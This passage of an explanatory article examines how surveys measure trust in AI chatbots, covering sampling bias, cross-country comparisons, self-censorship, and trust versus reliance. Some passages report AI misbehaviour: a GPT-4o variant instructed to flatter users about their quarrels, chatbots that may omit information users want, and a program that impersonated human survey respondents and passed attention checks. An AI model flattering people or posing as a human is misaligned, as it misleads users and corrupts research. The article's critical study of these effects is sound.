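| OII | December 2025 | Volunteers | 93% ever | 68% | 24% |
| Verian | December 2025 | Random addresses | 69% use AI tools | – | 21% |
| DSIT | November 2025 to March 2026 | Random addresses | 56% used AI that answers queries in text or speech in the last three months | – | – |
| Ipsos for the BBC | April to May 2025 | Online | 58% ever | 35% | – |

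The questions differ enough to explain some of the gaps. The OII asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and its description included chatbots inside websites and apps. Verian counted people who currently use AI tools for at least one purpose. Excluding participants who had tried a chatbot only once or twice, or who used one less than once a month, lowers the OII's share to 80% and narrows the gap with Verian's figure from 24 points to 11.

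Survey dates also matter. ISPreview reports that in the annual survey by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, the share of adults who say they use AI tools rose from 31% to 54% in one year. Weekly use must therefore have grown a good deal between the Ipsos survey and December.

Among the OII's Prolific participants, 24% use AI every day, compared with 21% of Verian's random panel, so Prolific doesn't seem to attract many more heavy users. It has fewer people who don't use chatbots at all and many more who use them once or a few times a week.

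### What happens if fewer people use chatbots?

Regular use was by far the strongest predictor of trust in the OII's data. After allowing for age, gender, education and politics, Enock and Margetts found that people who used chatbots at least weekly had 3.27 to 4.54 times the odds of trusting them, depending on the topic. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1. These odds ratios make it possible to estimate what the survey would have found with fewer weekly users.

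Elections are a good test because chatbots led newspapers and television by only 7 points, 63% to 56%. The odds ratio for this topic is 3.27, and weekly users made up 68% of the sample (73.4% of the 92.7% who had ever used a chatbot). Let p be the share of weekly users who trust chatbots on elections and r the share among everyone else. Then:

0.68p + 0.32r = 0.63

p / (1 − p) = 3.27 × r / (1 − r)

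The solution is p = 72% trust in chatbots among weekly users and r = 44% among everyone else. If weekly users were 35% of the public, as Ipsos found, overall trust in chatbots would be 0.35 × 72% + 0.65 × 44%, or 54%. That is 2 points below trust in newspapers and television instead of 7 points above. Trust in the two would be equal if 43% of the public used chatbots weekly.

The same calculation for the other topics, with each one's own odds ratio, gives the following.

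| Topic | Trust in chatbots, weekly users | Trust in chatbots, others | Estimate at 35% weekly use | Newspapers and television | Weekly use at which they are level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 72% | 44% | 54% | 56% | 43% |
| Personal relationships | 46% | 20% | 29% | 30% | 39% |
| Climate change | 80% | 49% | 60% | 60% | 37% |
| Public services | 79% | 53% | 62% | 57% | 15% |
| Health issues | 76% | 47% | 57% | 42% | none |
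| Legal matters | 80% | 46% | 58% | 42% | none |

On health and legal matters, even people who seldom or never use chatbots trust them more than newspapers and television, so surveying more or fewer users would not reverse the ranking. On three of the other topics, the chatbots' lead disappears among these people.

But 35% is probably too low for December 2025. In the Ipsos survey, six in ten of those who had ever used generative AI used it weekly, and among the OII's participants it was nearly three-quarters. Applying these proportions to Verian's 69% gives weekly use of between 42% and 51%. Trust in chatbots on elections would then be 56% to 58%, against 56% for newspapers and television. With about 650 people answering on the topic, that difference is too small to show which was trusted more.

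The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- Weekly users on Prolific trust chatbots as much as weekly users elsewhere, and the same is true of everyone else. This is the weakest assumption. People who join an online panel but rarely use chatbots may still be friendlier to technology than people who do neither, which would make the 44% too high.
- Trust in newspapers and television stays at 56% however many people use chatbots. If people who use chatbots less often trusted the news 10 points more than weekly users did, the two sources would be level at about 50% weekly use instead of 43%.
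- The odds ratio, which allows for age, gender, education and politics, also describes the plain difference between the two groups.
- The 3.27 is exact. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.26 to 4.76, which puts the level point anywhere between 32% and 49%.
- Nothing else about the sample changes. Graduates seemed slightly less inclined to trust chatbots on elections, though the difference could be due to chance. Reducing their share to a third would add between 1 and 2 points to trust in chatbots.

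Enock and Metharts have published the anonymised data, so anyone can replace the second and third assumptions with actual figures. They acknowledge in their limitations that participants are probably more digitally engaged than the general population, that their figures for overall use are unlikely to be representative, and that the results mainly describe people who use chatbots. They nonetheless call the sample nationally representative in their summary.

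The make-up of the sample can't explain why only 14% of Britons trusted chatbots in YouGov's poll. Even the less frequent chatbot users in the OII's survey trusted them far more than that on every topic, including personal relationships. Unless those users are very unlike other people who rarely use chatbots, most of the gap between the two surveys must come from their questions and scales.

### Could the same tilt explain the lead over politicians?

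A rougher version of this test can be applied to CIP's data on politicians. Suppose half of its participants used AI daily and 58% overall trusted chatbots. If daily users had between 3.27 and 4.54 times the odds of trusting chatbots, as weekly users did in Britain, then between 40% and 44% of the other participants trusted them. So even in a sample with no daily users, trust in chatbots would be well above trust in elected officials, which was 28%.

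In that extreme case, the lead would vanish only if no more than 28% of the others trusted chatbots. Then 88% of daily users would have to trust them to produce the overall 58%, which is an odds ratio of about 19. No association in the British data is nearly that strong.

This calculation uses an odds ratio from a different country and a different question, and it holds trust in elected officials constant. It also doesn't cover the billions of people Prolific doesn't reach, many of whom have never used a chatbot and may have no opinion of one. For people like CIP's participants, though, heavy use of AI is unlikely to be the main reason chatbots rank above politicians.

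### How far off are volunteer samples in general?

Survey answers about trust can't be checked against a correct value, but answers to some other questions can. In 2021 Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to six samples of about 5,000 American adults each. Three samples came from panels recruited by random selection from address lists, and three came from commercial sources of volunteers. Pew compared the answers with 28 benchmarks from official sources, on subjects such as health, work, family and voting.

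According to Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, the volunteer samples were off by 5.8 points on average and the random panels by 2.6. All the volunteer suppliers had set quotas for age, gender, race and education, and Pew weighted all six samples the same way, but the difference remained. For adults under 30, the volunteer samples were off by 11.2 points and the random panels by 3.6.

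An error of 6 points wouldn't reverse the 30-point lead CIP found, but it is nearly as large as the lead the OII found on elections. Pew didn't name its suppliers, and volunteer panels vary in quality. In a 2023 comparison of five sources of online participants, Benjamin Douglas, Patrick Ewell and Markus Brauer found that people from Prolific were among the most likely to pay attention and follow instructions. Pew's average may therefore overstate the error in Prolific samples. But attentive participants can still be unusually fond of chatbots.

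### People who don't answer truthfully

Pew traced much of the error to what it calls "bogus respondents", who make little or no effort to answer truthfully and usually say yes. When it asked everyone 16 yes-or-no questions, 8% of adults in the volunteer samples answered yes to at least ten, as did 15% of those under 30 and 19% of Hispanic adults. In the random panels, the share was 1% to 2% in each group. In another Pew experiment, 12% of volunteers under 30 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine.

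How much such participants distort a trust ranking depends on the question. If 8% of participants say they trust everything on the list, they raise every item by a similar amount and slightly shrink the gaps. If that were true of CIP's survey, removing them would lower trust in chatbots from 58% to 54% and trust in elected officials from 28% to 22%, widening the chatbots' lead from 30 to 33 points.

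A single statement has no such protection. Removing the same 8% of respondents would lower agreement that AI could make better decisions than government representatives from 38% to 33%. Insincere answers are also more common among young people, so they can create an age gap where none exists. In Barna's poll about AI and pastors, 39% of Generation Z agreed, against 30% of all adults. If Barna's respondents had been insincere at the same rates as Pew's volunteers, the sincere figures would be 28% and 24%, a gap of 4 points instead of 9. Nobody has measured how many of Barna's respondents were insincere.

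Weighting doesn't solve the problem of bogus answers. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) points out that the established methods for making volunteer samples more representative assume that people answer accurately. If many of the young respondents are bogus, giving young people more weight also gives the bogus answers more weight.

Pollsters can catch inattentive respondents by including a fake answer option. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), based on a random panel of 2,015 American adults in October 2026, listed a fictitious AI service for this purpose. Epoch AI first reported that nobody had picked it, but later corrected this because Ipsos, which runs the panel, deletes anyone who does before handing over the data. Readers therefore can't tell how many people picked it.

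### Answers written by AI

Pollsters now also have to worry that a respondent may not be a person. In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, described a program that completes surveys on its own. It kept up a consistent invented identity, remembered its earlier answers, and passed 99.8% of the attention checks he gave it. In the abstract, available in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research* (2025), Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response comes from a human.

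Westwood showed that such a program could fool a survey but did not show that many already do. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accept that AI could cause problems for survey research, but argue that Westwood and others overstate the danger and treat separate risks as one. The journal rejected their reply in May 2026, and they published it themselves. One of them works for Prolific, and David Rothschild used to advise the company.

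Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data* sums up another analysis with the words "Not yet". That analysis also has two authors from Prolific and a former adviser. Its other authors said Prolific hadn't paid them for the work. Natalia Pinzón, a geographer who has studied the integrity of online surveys and was not involved, called the analysis "rigorous" but thinks organised fraud by humans is a broader problem.

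In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman, a psychologist who studies online data quality, describes an international trade in paid surveys, in which people swap tips on getting in and sell each other worker accounts. Many apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little English. This would matter more for CIP than for a survey of one country, because someone who pretended to live in a region with unfilled places would get into the study and be counted as living there. Prolific says it verifies its participants rigorously, which should keep out some of these people.

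Sincere participants also use chatbots to answer surveys. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34% of people from a popular online research platform said they had used a language model to answer open-ended questions. Text from language models was more uniform and more positive than what people wrote before ChatGPT, particularly when it described social groups.

Ticking a box about trust takes less effort than asking a chatbot which box to tick, so chatbot help probably has little effect on the rankings. It could affect the rest of the Global Dialogues, where participants write statements and vote on each other's. It would also be odd if a third of the respondents to a survey about trust in AI had relied on AI to fill it in.

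### The case for volunteers

Volunteer samples are quick and cheap. Banks says that a round of the Global Dialogues takes one to two weeks from question design to first results, compared with three to six months for traditional research on this scale. That speed is useful because the share of adults using AI can rise by more than 20 points in a year. The advantage is smaller within a single country, since Verian questioned its random panel in three days. But building such a panel is expensive, and nobody has one for the whole world. Hadfield and Konya point out that there is no complete list of the world's population to draw a random sample from. Researchers who want a better sample than a 60-country volunteer survey provides often have to cover far fewer countries.

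Volunteer samples also work well for experiments, because random assignment gives each group about the same mix of AI enthusiasts. Langer and colleagues could therefore use Prolific to compare names for AI without a representative sample. The choice of name may still have a larger effect on people who have never used a chatbot, and Prolific has few of them.

Random samples can also be skewed, because the people invited choose whether to take part. According to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 87% of invited panel members took part, but the response rate is 3% once Pew counts everyone who declined to join the panel or has since left it. DSIT got answers from about 21% of the adults it tried to reach.

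Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random selection is no longer a reliable sign of accurate data. They work for Verasight, which sells both random-sample and volunteer surveys, and they disclose this at the start. Pew's comparison supports them on one benchmark. All three random panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, while two of the volunteer samples were within 1 point and the third was 3 points too high.

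Pew says this happens because people who are active in politics and their communities are more willing to join a random panel. Such people probably also trust public institutions more than other people do. If so, random panels somewhat overstate trust in institutions and volunteer panels somewhat overstate trust in chatbots, so the two kinds of survey would produce different rankings even with identical questions.

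## Can the ranking be compared between countries?

The Global Dialogues combine about 1,000 people from some 70 countries into one ranking. That leaves roughly 15 people per country, too few to rank anything within a single one, and the combined order may not match the order in any country. Suppose a pollster finds these shares who trust each item in two equally large samples:

| | Country A | Country B | Combined |
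|---|---|---|---|
| Elected officials | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Chatbots | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Faith leaders | 20% | 60% | 40% |

Chatbots rank second in both countries but first in the combined ranking, because the two publics hold opposite views of officials and faith leaders, and averaging their answers puts both groups below chatbots.

A global figure also depends on how many people each country contributes. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries and found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems. Each country contributed between 1,001 and 1,098 people, so Estonia counts for about as much as India. More than half the population of these countries lives in India or China, where 76% and 68% were willing to trust AI, so weighting by population would raise the global figure to around 60%. CIP sets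 the number of participants from each region by population, so its global figures are a different kind of average.

### What has to match

Reporting each country separately avoids these problems, but a comparison still requires measurement equivalence, meaning that the question works the same way everywhere. Researchers test this by asking several questions about the same attitude and assuming that each answer depends on a person's underlying trust:

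answer = intercept + loading × trust + error

The intercept is the average answer of people with zero trust, and the loading is how much the answer rises with each extra unit of trust. Equivalence has three levels, each stricter than the one before:

- **Same structure (configural equivalence).** The same questions group together in every country. If questions about competence and honesty form one group in Finland and two in China, they don't measure the same thing.
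- **Same loadings (metric equivalence).** An extra unit of trust raises the answer by the same amount everywhere. Researchers can then compare how strongly trust is related to age, for example.
- **Same intercepts (scalar equivalence).** People with equal trust give the same answer on average, whichever country they live in. A comparison of averages needs this level.

Suppose average trust is 4 in two countries and the loading is 0.8 in both. If the intercept is 0.6 in one country and 1.4 in the other, the average answers are 3.8 and 4.6. Gillespie and colleagues report these averages for the United States and South Africa on a seven-point scale, so in principle the two publics could have the same average trust.

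National answering habits affect the order of items within a country less than they affect the scores themselves. If South Africans habitually answer every question 0.8 points higher, the gap between their ratings of chatbots and politicians stays the same. Comparing that gap between countries is misleading only when a national habit affects one item more than the other. Most trust surveys can't detect this because they ask only one question per item, which isn't enough to separate answering habits from actual trust.

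### The two largest comparisons

Gillespie and colleagues, of the University of Melbourne, had funding from the accounting firm KPMG but say they did the research independently. They recruited through online panels between November 2024 and January 2025, and matched each sample to official statistics on age, gender and region as far as they could. They measured trust with seven questions, such as how willing people are to rely on an AI system's output or share information with it. In the 17 countries that the International Monetary Fund classes as emerging economies, 57% of respondents were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies.

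| Country | Willing to trust AI | Use AI at least every few months | Sample with a university degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 79% | 92% | 78% |
| India | 76% | 92% | 87% |
| Egypt | 71% | 90% | 82% |
| China | 68% | 89% | 76% |
| Norway | 54% | 71% | 61% |
| Japan | 28% | 50% | 57% |
| Finland | 25% | 55% | 35% |

Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Who lets AI take over?*, which analysed the answers of 30,994 internet users in 35 countries. A Saudi cultural centre and the analytics company PSB Insights collected the data in July and August 2023. Respondents agreed or disagreed with four statements about giving AI a role in their lives.

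| Statement | Average agreement | Range across countries |
|---|---|---|
| Would use an AI companion for support in day-to-day tasks | 76% | 51% to 89% |
| Would talk through a minor mental health challenge with a chatbot | 61% | 33% to 86% |
| Would let their child have an AI teacher | 50% | 25% to 77% |
| Would let an AI doctor diagnose them | 45% | 26% to 71% |

Willingness was very high in Egypt and much lower in France. The highest and lowest countries were still nearly 30 points apart after Yankouskaya and colleagues adjusted for gender, trust in online information, optimism and other personal traits. They caution that the survey and its weights weren't designed for comparing countries. They add that people may have understood "companion" differently, and the statement sounds more like a description of an assistant than of a friend.

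Both teams checked whether their questions fit together statistically, but the models they report pool the answers from all countries. Such a model can fit well even if the intercepts differ between countries.

### Why would people in poorer countries report more trust?

Both teams think most of the difference is real. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI can fill gaps where doctors and other services are scarce. In emerging economies, 82% of people had experienced or observed benefits from AI, compared with 65% in advanced ones. Yankouskaya and colleagues add that a private chatbot may appeal more where mental illness carries a stigma, and that China, India and the Gulf states present AI as a route to national progress.

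Norway and Finland fit the idea that experience matters. Both are rich Nordic countries, but Norwegians use AI more, and 42% of them have had some training in it, compared with 31% of Finns. But more use doesn't always go with more trust. In 17 countries that the Melbourne team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees who use AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%.

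Another possible cause is response style, because a habit of choosing high points on a scale (acquiescence) may be more common in some countries than in others. If people in emerging economies gave high answers to everything, they would also report more worry about AI than people in advanced economies. They reported less worry (56% against 64%) and far more optimism (82% against 61%). This is evidence against acquiescence, but a habit of giving polite, favourable answers would produce the same pattern.

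The samples also differ between countries. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that online samples in emerging economies tend to be better educated, younger, more urban and more affluent than the population. About four in five respondents in Nigeria, India, Egypt and China had a degree. Across all countries, 52% of graduates were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% of other respondents. If only one in ten Nigerian adults had a degree, correcting for that gap would lower Nigeria's figure from 79% to about 70%, still 45 points above Finland's.

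Gillespie and colleagues ran a similar check, and their pattern held after they controlled for age and education. They did not control for income, although trust differed much more by income than by education. Of people who placed themselves in a high income group, 69% were willing to trust AI, against 32% of those in a low one. Samples that are richer than the public could therefore explain more of the gap than the check suggests.

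The word "trust" may also change meaning in translation. French *confiance* and Spanish *confianza* cover both trust and confidence. The Melbourne team had one translator put the questions into each language and another translate them back into English, which catches mistakes but can miss a difference in tone. The team's questions about whether AI is accurate, safe and so on are a better test. On that measure, 69% of people in emerging economies and 52% in advanced ones considered AI trustworthy. This 17-point gap is almost the same as the 18-point gap in willingness to trust, so the translation of one word is unlikely to be the main cause of the difference.

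### When criticising the state feels risky

All these explanations concern trust in AI. Fear of criticising the state mainly affects what people say about the government, so it can change the ranking within a country.

Researchers can reduce this fear with a list experiment. They randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees three neutral statements, such as "I consider myself a sports fan", and the other sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as a statement of support for the government. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with. As the Hoover Institution explains, the difference between the groups' averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement. If the averages are 1.80 and 2.45, that share is 65%.

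Nobody can tell which statements a person agreed with, unless the person agreed with none or all of them. The result is less precise, however, because the harmless statements add random variation.

Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, ran four list experiments in an online survey in China, using common questions about support for the regime. They estimate that self-censorship raises reported support by 16 to 22 percentage points when researchers ask directly. Wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents self-censored most. Online panels reach wealthy, urban and young people most easily, so an online trust survey in China may overstate support for the government more than a survey of the whole population would.

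Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found approval of the Chinese Communist Party above 90% with direct questions and between 50% and 70% with list experiments. They regard the list-experiment figures as an upper bound, since some people may not trust a list's anonymity either. According to USC Dornsife, the college where two of them work, direct questions overstated support by up to 28.5 points.

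Hickel's *Support for government in China* lists other studies that put trust in national leaders at 62% and support for the central government at 77%, and an earlier one that found only 4 points of exaggeration. Even the lower estimates are well above the OECD's figure of 40% for trust in national governments.

Careless answers can also lower the estimate from a list experiment. Random answers average 1.5 on a list of three items and 2 on a list of four, so they pull the estimate toward 50%. But if true support were 90%, about 60% of respondents would have to answer at random to bring the estimate down to 66%, which is hard to believe.

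*In Search of Self-Censorship* reports that people in many authoritarian states skip questions about the regime no more often than people in democracies do. This may mean that the questions aren't especially sensitive there, but frightened people might also give a favourable answer because they think skipping the question looks suspicious. The paper also reports more self-censorship where nobody can compete for the top office in elections, as in China.

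Some people may also give the approved answer for reasons other than fear. The China Leadership Monitor notes a concern that some Chinese citizens treat a survey as a test with right and wrong answers. These respondents could count the statement about the government even in a list experiment, which would then miss the exaggeration.

### What this does to a ranking

In China, direct questions put the party at over 90%, according to Carter, Carter and Schick, and AI at 68%, according to the Melbourne team. The list estimates put the party at 50% to 70%, so it could be level with AI or well behind it. Because the figures come from different surveys that asked different questions, they show only that the order could change.

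People may also be guarded in their answers about AI. Criticising DeepSeek, a prominent national product, might feel like criticising the state, which could partly explain why trust in the two was correlated among Huang and colleagues' respondents. A list experiment about the government alone wouldn't correct for that.

In a democracy, people can complain about politicians without risk and may even be expected to. A government can therefore rank higher in one country than in another partly because criticism is more dangerous there. Robinson and Tannenberg warn that this may systematically bias comparisons of support between types of regime.

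The bias makes the chatbots' lead over elected officials in CIP's results look smaller. Suppose a fifth of CIP's participants lived in countries where people overstate their trust in officials by 19 points, the middle of Robinson and Tannenberg's range. Correcting for this would lower trust in elected officials from 28% to about 24% and widen the chatbots' lead from 30 points to about 34.

Stanford HAI reports that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it, while people in North America and Europe are more sceptical on both counts. Countries with more trust in AI may therefore also have more trust in the state. If so, a country's overall level of trust is a poor guide to which of the two its people trust more.

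### Anchoring vignettes

In 2004, Gary King and colleagues proposed a way to correct for response style. Respondents rate themselves and then rate short descriptions of invented people on the same scale. Because everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in how respondents rate the invented people show how they use the scale.

A vignette about chatbots might read: "Amina asks a chatbot about her taxes. She checks every answer on the official website before she acts on it. How much does Amina trust the chatbot?" Suppose a Finn rates Amina's trust 3 out of 7 and her own 4, while a Nigerian rates Amina's trust 6 and her own 5. Relative to Amina, the Finn trusts chatbots more and the Nigerian trusts them less, even though the Nigerian's raw score for her own trust is higher.

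King and colleagues found a reversal of this kind when they asked people how much say they have in government. Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexicans did, although Mexico had competitive elections and China didn't. When the researchers compared the answers with the vignettes, Mexicans ranked higher.

The method assumes that people rate themselves and the invented person by the same standard, and that everyone understands the description in the same way. The first assumption fails when people are afraid, because someone who hides a low opinion of the government has no reason to hide an opinion of Amina. Vignettes therefore can't replace list experiments.

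Yankouskaya and colleagues also recommend adding vignettes to future surveys. People in every country would get the same scenarios for each role AI might play and say how they would respond and why. This would make it clearer what "companion" means, but it wouldn't show how people use the scale.

### A scale built in China

Most researchers start with questions written elsewhere and translate them. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) started from existing theories and questionnaires, but revised the questions after a pilot survey and 68 interviews with students and teachers at a high school. They then tested 14 items on 934 people.

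Widely used models of trust separate three beliefs: that someone is competent, means well and is honest. The answers in China didn't divide that way. Two of the three items about good intentions grouped with competence, as did both items about honesty. Lai and colleagues dropped those four and kept ten items in three groups:

- **Instrumental trust:** the AI is capable, stable and understands what the user needs.
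- **Relational trust:** it shows care and warmth and communicates appropriately.
- **Transparency-grounded trust:** the user would trust it more if it explained itself and gave its sources.

The result matters for CIP's question about acting in a person's "best interests", which is about good intentions. If Chinese users mostly judge a chatbot's intentions by how well it works, they may be rating its quality more than its loyalty when they answer. Lai and colleagues surveyed only one country, so the same may be true elsewhere.

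The transparency items are a weak measure of trust because they cover what would raise it, not how much of it there is. A person who scores 1 out of 5 on the other two groups of items and 5 on transparency gets an overall score of 2.3, while someone who scores 2 on all three gets 2.0, so the person who trusts AI less can have the higher score. When the researchers analysed the three groups of items together, people with higher transparency scores used AI less often.

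The sample was also young and educated, with an average age of 29, and 66% had a bachelor's degree or higher. Comparing China with Finland would require asking Finns the same ten questions and checking all three levels of equivalence. If the Finnish answers fell into different groups from the Chinese ones, the comparison would fail at the first level, even if the scale works well in China.

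## Is saying you trust AI the same as relying on it?

The Chinese participants in Lai and colleagues' survey seemed to judge whether a chatbot means well by how well it works. Many philosophers would say that such people rely on the chatbot but don't strictly trust it. Relying on something means acting on its output or performance, which people can do whatever they think of it. For example, passengers rely every day on train companies they can't stand. If trust and reliance can also differ for chatbots, trust ratings don't show whether people follow a chatbot's advice.

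### Betrayal, interests and choice

The philosopher Annette Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust* distinguishes trust from mere reliance by arguing that only someone we trust can betray us. For Baier, trusting people means depending on their goodwill, which gives them a chance to do harm. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them without betraying them, because they were relying on his habits and not on his goodwill.

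The political scientist Russell Hardin argued that a customer trusts a mechanic if she believes he wants to keep her as a customer and will look after her interests for that reason. This requires knowing something about the other person's motives. Hardin concluded that most citizens know too little about officials to trust their government in this sense.

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished trust from confidence. People trust when they take a risk they could have avoided, such as hiring a babysitter, and they regret their choice if it goes wrong. They have confidence in things they can't avoid or never think of avoiding, such as money, and if those fail they blame something other than their own choice.

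Applied to a trust battery, the three accounts classify the same items differently.

| | A chatbot | An elected representative |
|---|---|---|
| Baier | Reliance, if a program has no goodwill | Trust |
| Hardin | Reliance, unless the user is thinking of a company that wants to keep customers | Rarely trust, because voters know too little about the person |
| Luhmann | Trust, because the user chose it and could have done without it | Trust in a candidate the voter picked, confidence in the system of government |

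Only Luhmann's account makes the chatbot the clearer case of trust.

### Is AI the kind of thing people can trust?

In 2020 the philosopher Mark Ryan considered three kinds of theory about trust and argued that nobody can trust an AI. Affective theories require the trusted party to care about the person who trusts it. Normative theories require the trusted party to be responsible for what it does. Ryan thinks AI meets neither condition because it has no emotions and can't bear responsibility. Rational theories require only a well-founded prediction that the other party will perform. AI can meet that condition, as a bridge can, and Ryan concludes that these theories describe reliance and not trust.

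The comparison with a bridge works better for older software than for chatbots, because a chatbot can flatter its users or leave out something they would want to know. Whether that amounts to betrayal depends on whether betrayal requires a motive, and people who think current AI systems have something like goals of their own will reject Ryan's premise.

Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, reply that even if the philosophers are right, people may still treat AI as a social agent. In experiments since the 1990s, people have applied social rules to computers. In a more recent study, participants found it natural to talk about trusting an AI, but not about trusting the moon or a number. People also say "I trust my brakes" without thinking that brakes have good intentions, so it matters more that the same study suggests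 people think AI can have them. An attitude toward a chatbot can be real trust even if it is misplaced, just as someone who trusts a swindler really does trust him.

### One verb for two attitudes

If Ryan is right about most users, a survey that asks about "trust" measures reliance when the item is a chatbot and trust when the item is a politician. Suppose a voter thinks that a chatbot and her member of parliament each get the facts right four times out of five. She says she trusts the chatbot because she sees it as a tool with a decent record, but she says she doesn't trust the politician because she suspects his errors are deliberate. Her answers show much more trust in the chatbot, although she considers the two equally accurate.

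The evidence on what people judge is mixed. Everett and colleagues cite a study of 20 AI systems in which perceived performance predicted overall trust better for some, such as Google Maps, and perceived morality predicted it better for others, such as autonomous killer drones. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) found that people's answers about generative AI fell into four groups: competence, benevolence and integrity, emotional trust, and perceived risk. Those respondents distinguished an AI's competence from its intentions, whereas Lai and colleagues' respondents mostly didn't. Some people therefore seem to judge a chatbot's intentions when a question mentions them, but nobody knows how many of CIP's participants did when asked about their "best interests".

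### Use and doubt in the United States

In February 2026, 49% of US adults told Pew that they use AI chatbots, and 24% used them every day. In August 2024, 33% had ever used one. The question changed from "Have you ever used" to "Do you ever use", according to the newer survey's questionnaire, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026). Someone who tried a chatbot once and gave up could say yes to the older question and no to the newer one, so the change in wording probably doesn't exaggerate the growth.

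The same survey found a good deal of doubt:

- 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one.
- 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly.
- 71% thought it would make their personal information less secure.
- 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.

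Americans don't necessarily rely on something they distrust, because the users and the doubters could be different people. Some overlap is certain, since 49% of adults use chatbots and 71% expect AI to make their data less secure. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of adults are in both groups. By the same arithmetic, at least 12% use chatbots and think AI is moving too fast. The 49% who use chatbots and the 40% who expect AI to harm society needn't overlap at all, but they probably do, because adults under 30 are more pessimistic about AI than older adults and use chatbots much more.

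None of these questions measures whether people trust a chatbot. A person can believe without contradiction that ChatGPT gives good recipes and that AI will be bad for the country. Pew's figures therefore show a gap between people's use of AI and their fears about its wider effects, not between their use of a product and their trust in it.

Doubt also keeps some people from using chatbots. Among those who don't use them, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, followed by worries about data privacy and accuracy. Those who do use chatbots rely on them to different degrees, since looking something up and checking it elsewhere requires little trust. Among all adults, 42% use chatbots to search for information, 20% for medical advice and 10% for emotional support.

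### Less trust, similar influence

An experiment can change people's trust and then check whether their reliance changes too. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* did this with the 2,610 people who discussed a quarrel of their own with a flattering chatbot, a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable. One group saw a warning that the chatbot may agree with users even when they are wrong, and another saw the same warning with a sentence on the harm this does to relationships and well-being.

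Afterwards, the participants rated their trust in the chatbot, how right they had been in the quarrel, and how much they agreed with statements such as "I should apologize for what happened." The table shows the effect of each warning compared with no label, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals for the measures of influence.

| Outcome | Warning about flattery | Warning with harms |
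|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

The warnings lowered trust slightly, and chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The researchers detected no effect on how right people felt they were or on their willingness to make amends. They conclude that warnings change how people see a chatbot without reducing its influence, and that laws requiring such labels may give users a false sense of protection.

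The paper's title is stronger than these figures justify. Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter, and said they would conclude that a warning had no meaningful effect on influence only if its confidence interval ruled out an improvement that large. Of the four intervals for the two warnings about flattery, only the one for the stronger warning's effect on willingness to repair does so. The other three reach 0.17, 0.19 and 0.20. The warnings may therefore have reduced the chatbot's influence about as much as they reduced trust. The researchers also measured influence only by questionnaire and did not check who apologised.

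Participants who saw a plain statement that the chatbot flatters people trusted it only slightly less, and they felt about as justified after the conversation as the other participants did. A pollster who recorded only the drop in trust would overestimate how much a warning protects people.

### Weight of advice

Psychologists who study advice often measure reliance with a number. A participant makes an estimate, receives advice, and then makes a final estimate. The weight of advice is how far the participant moved toward the advice:

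weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant guesses that a city will receive 200 complaints about potholes next month. The adviser says 300, and the participant settles on 240. The weight of advice is 40 / 100, or 0.4. A value of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully.

The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate. It falls below 0 if someone moves away from the advice and rises above 1 if they overshoot it, and researchers usually set such values to 0 or 1 or drop them. Averages can also mislead, since a mean of 0.4 could come from everybody moving 40% of the way to the advice, or from 40% of people adopting it outright while the rest ignore it. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick showed in 2009 that many people do pick one estimate instead of blending the two.

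The weight also depends on people's faith in themselves. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, assume that people average their own estimate with the advice according to how precise they think each one is. If r is the perceived precision of the adviser divided by the perceived precision of one's own estimate, then:

final estimate = (first estimate + r × advice) / (1 + r)

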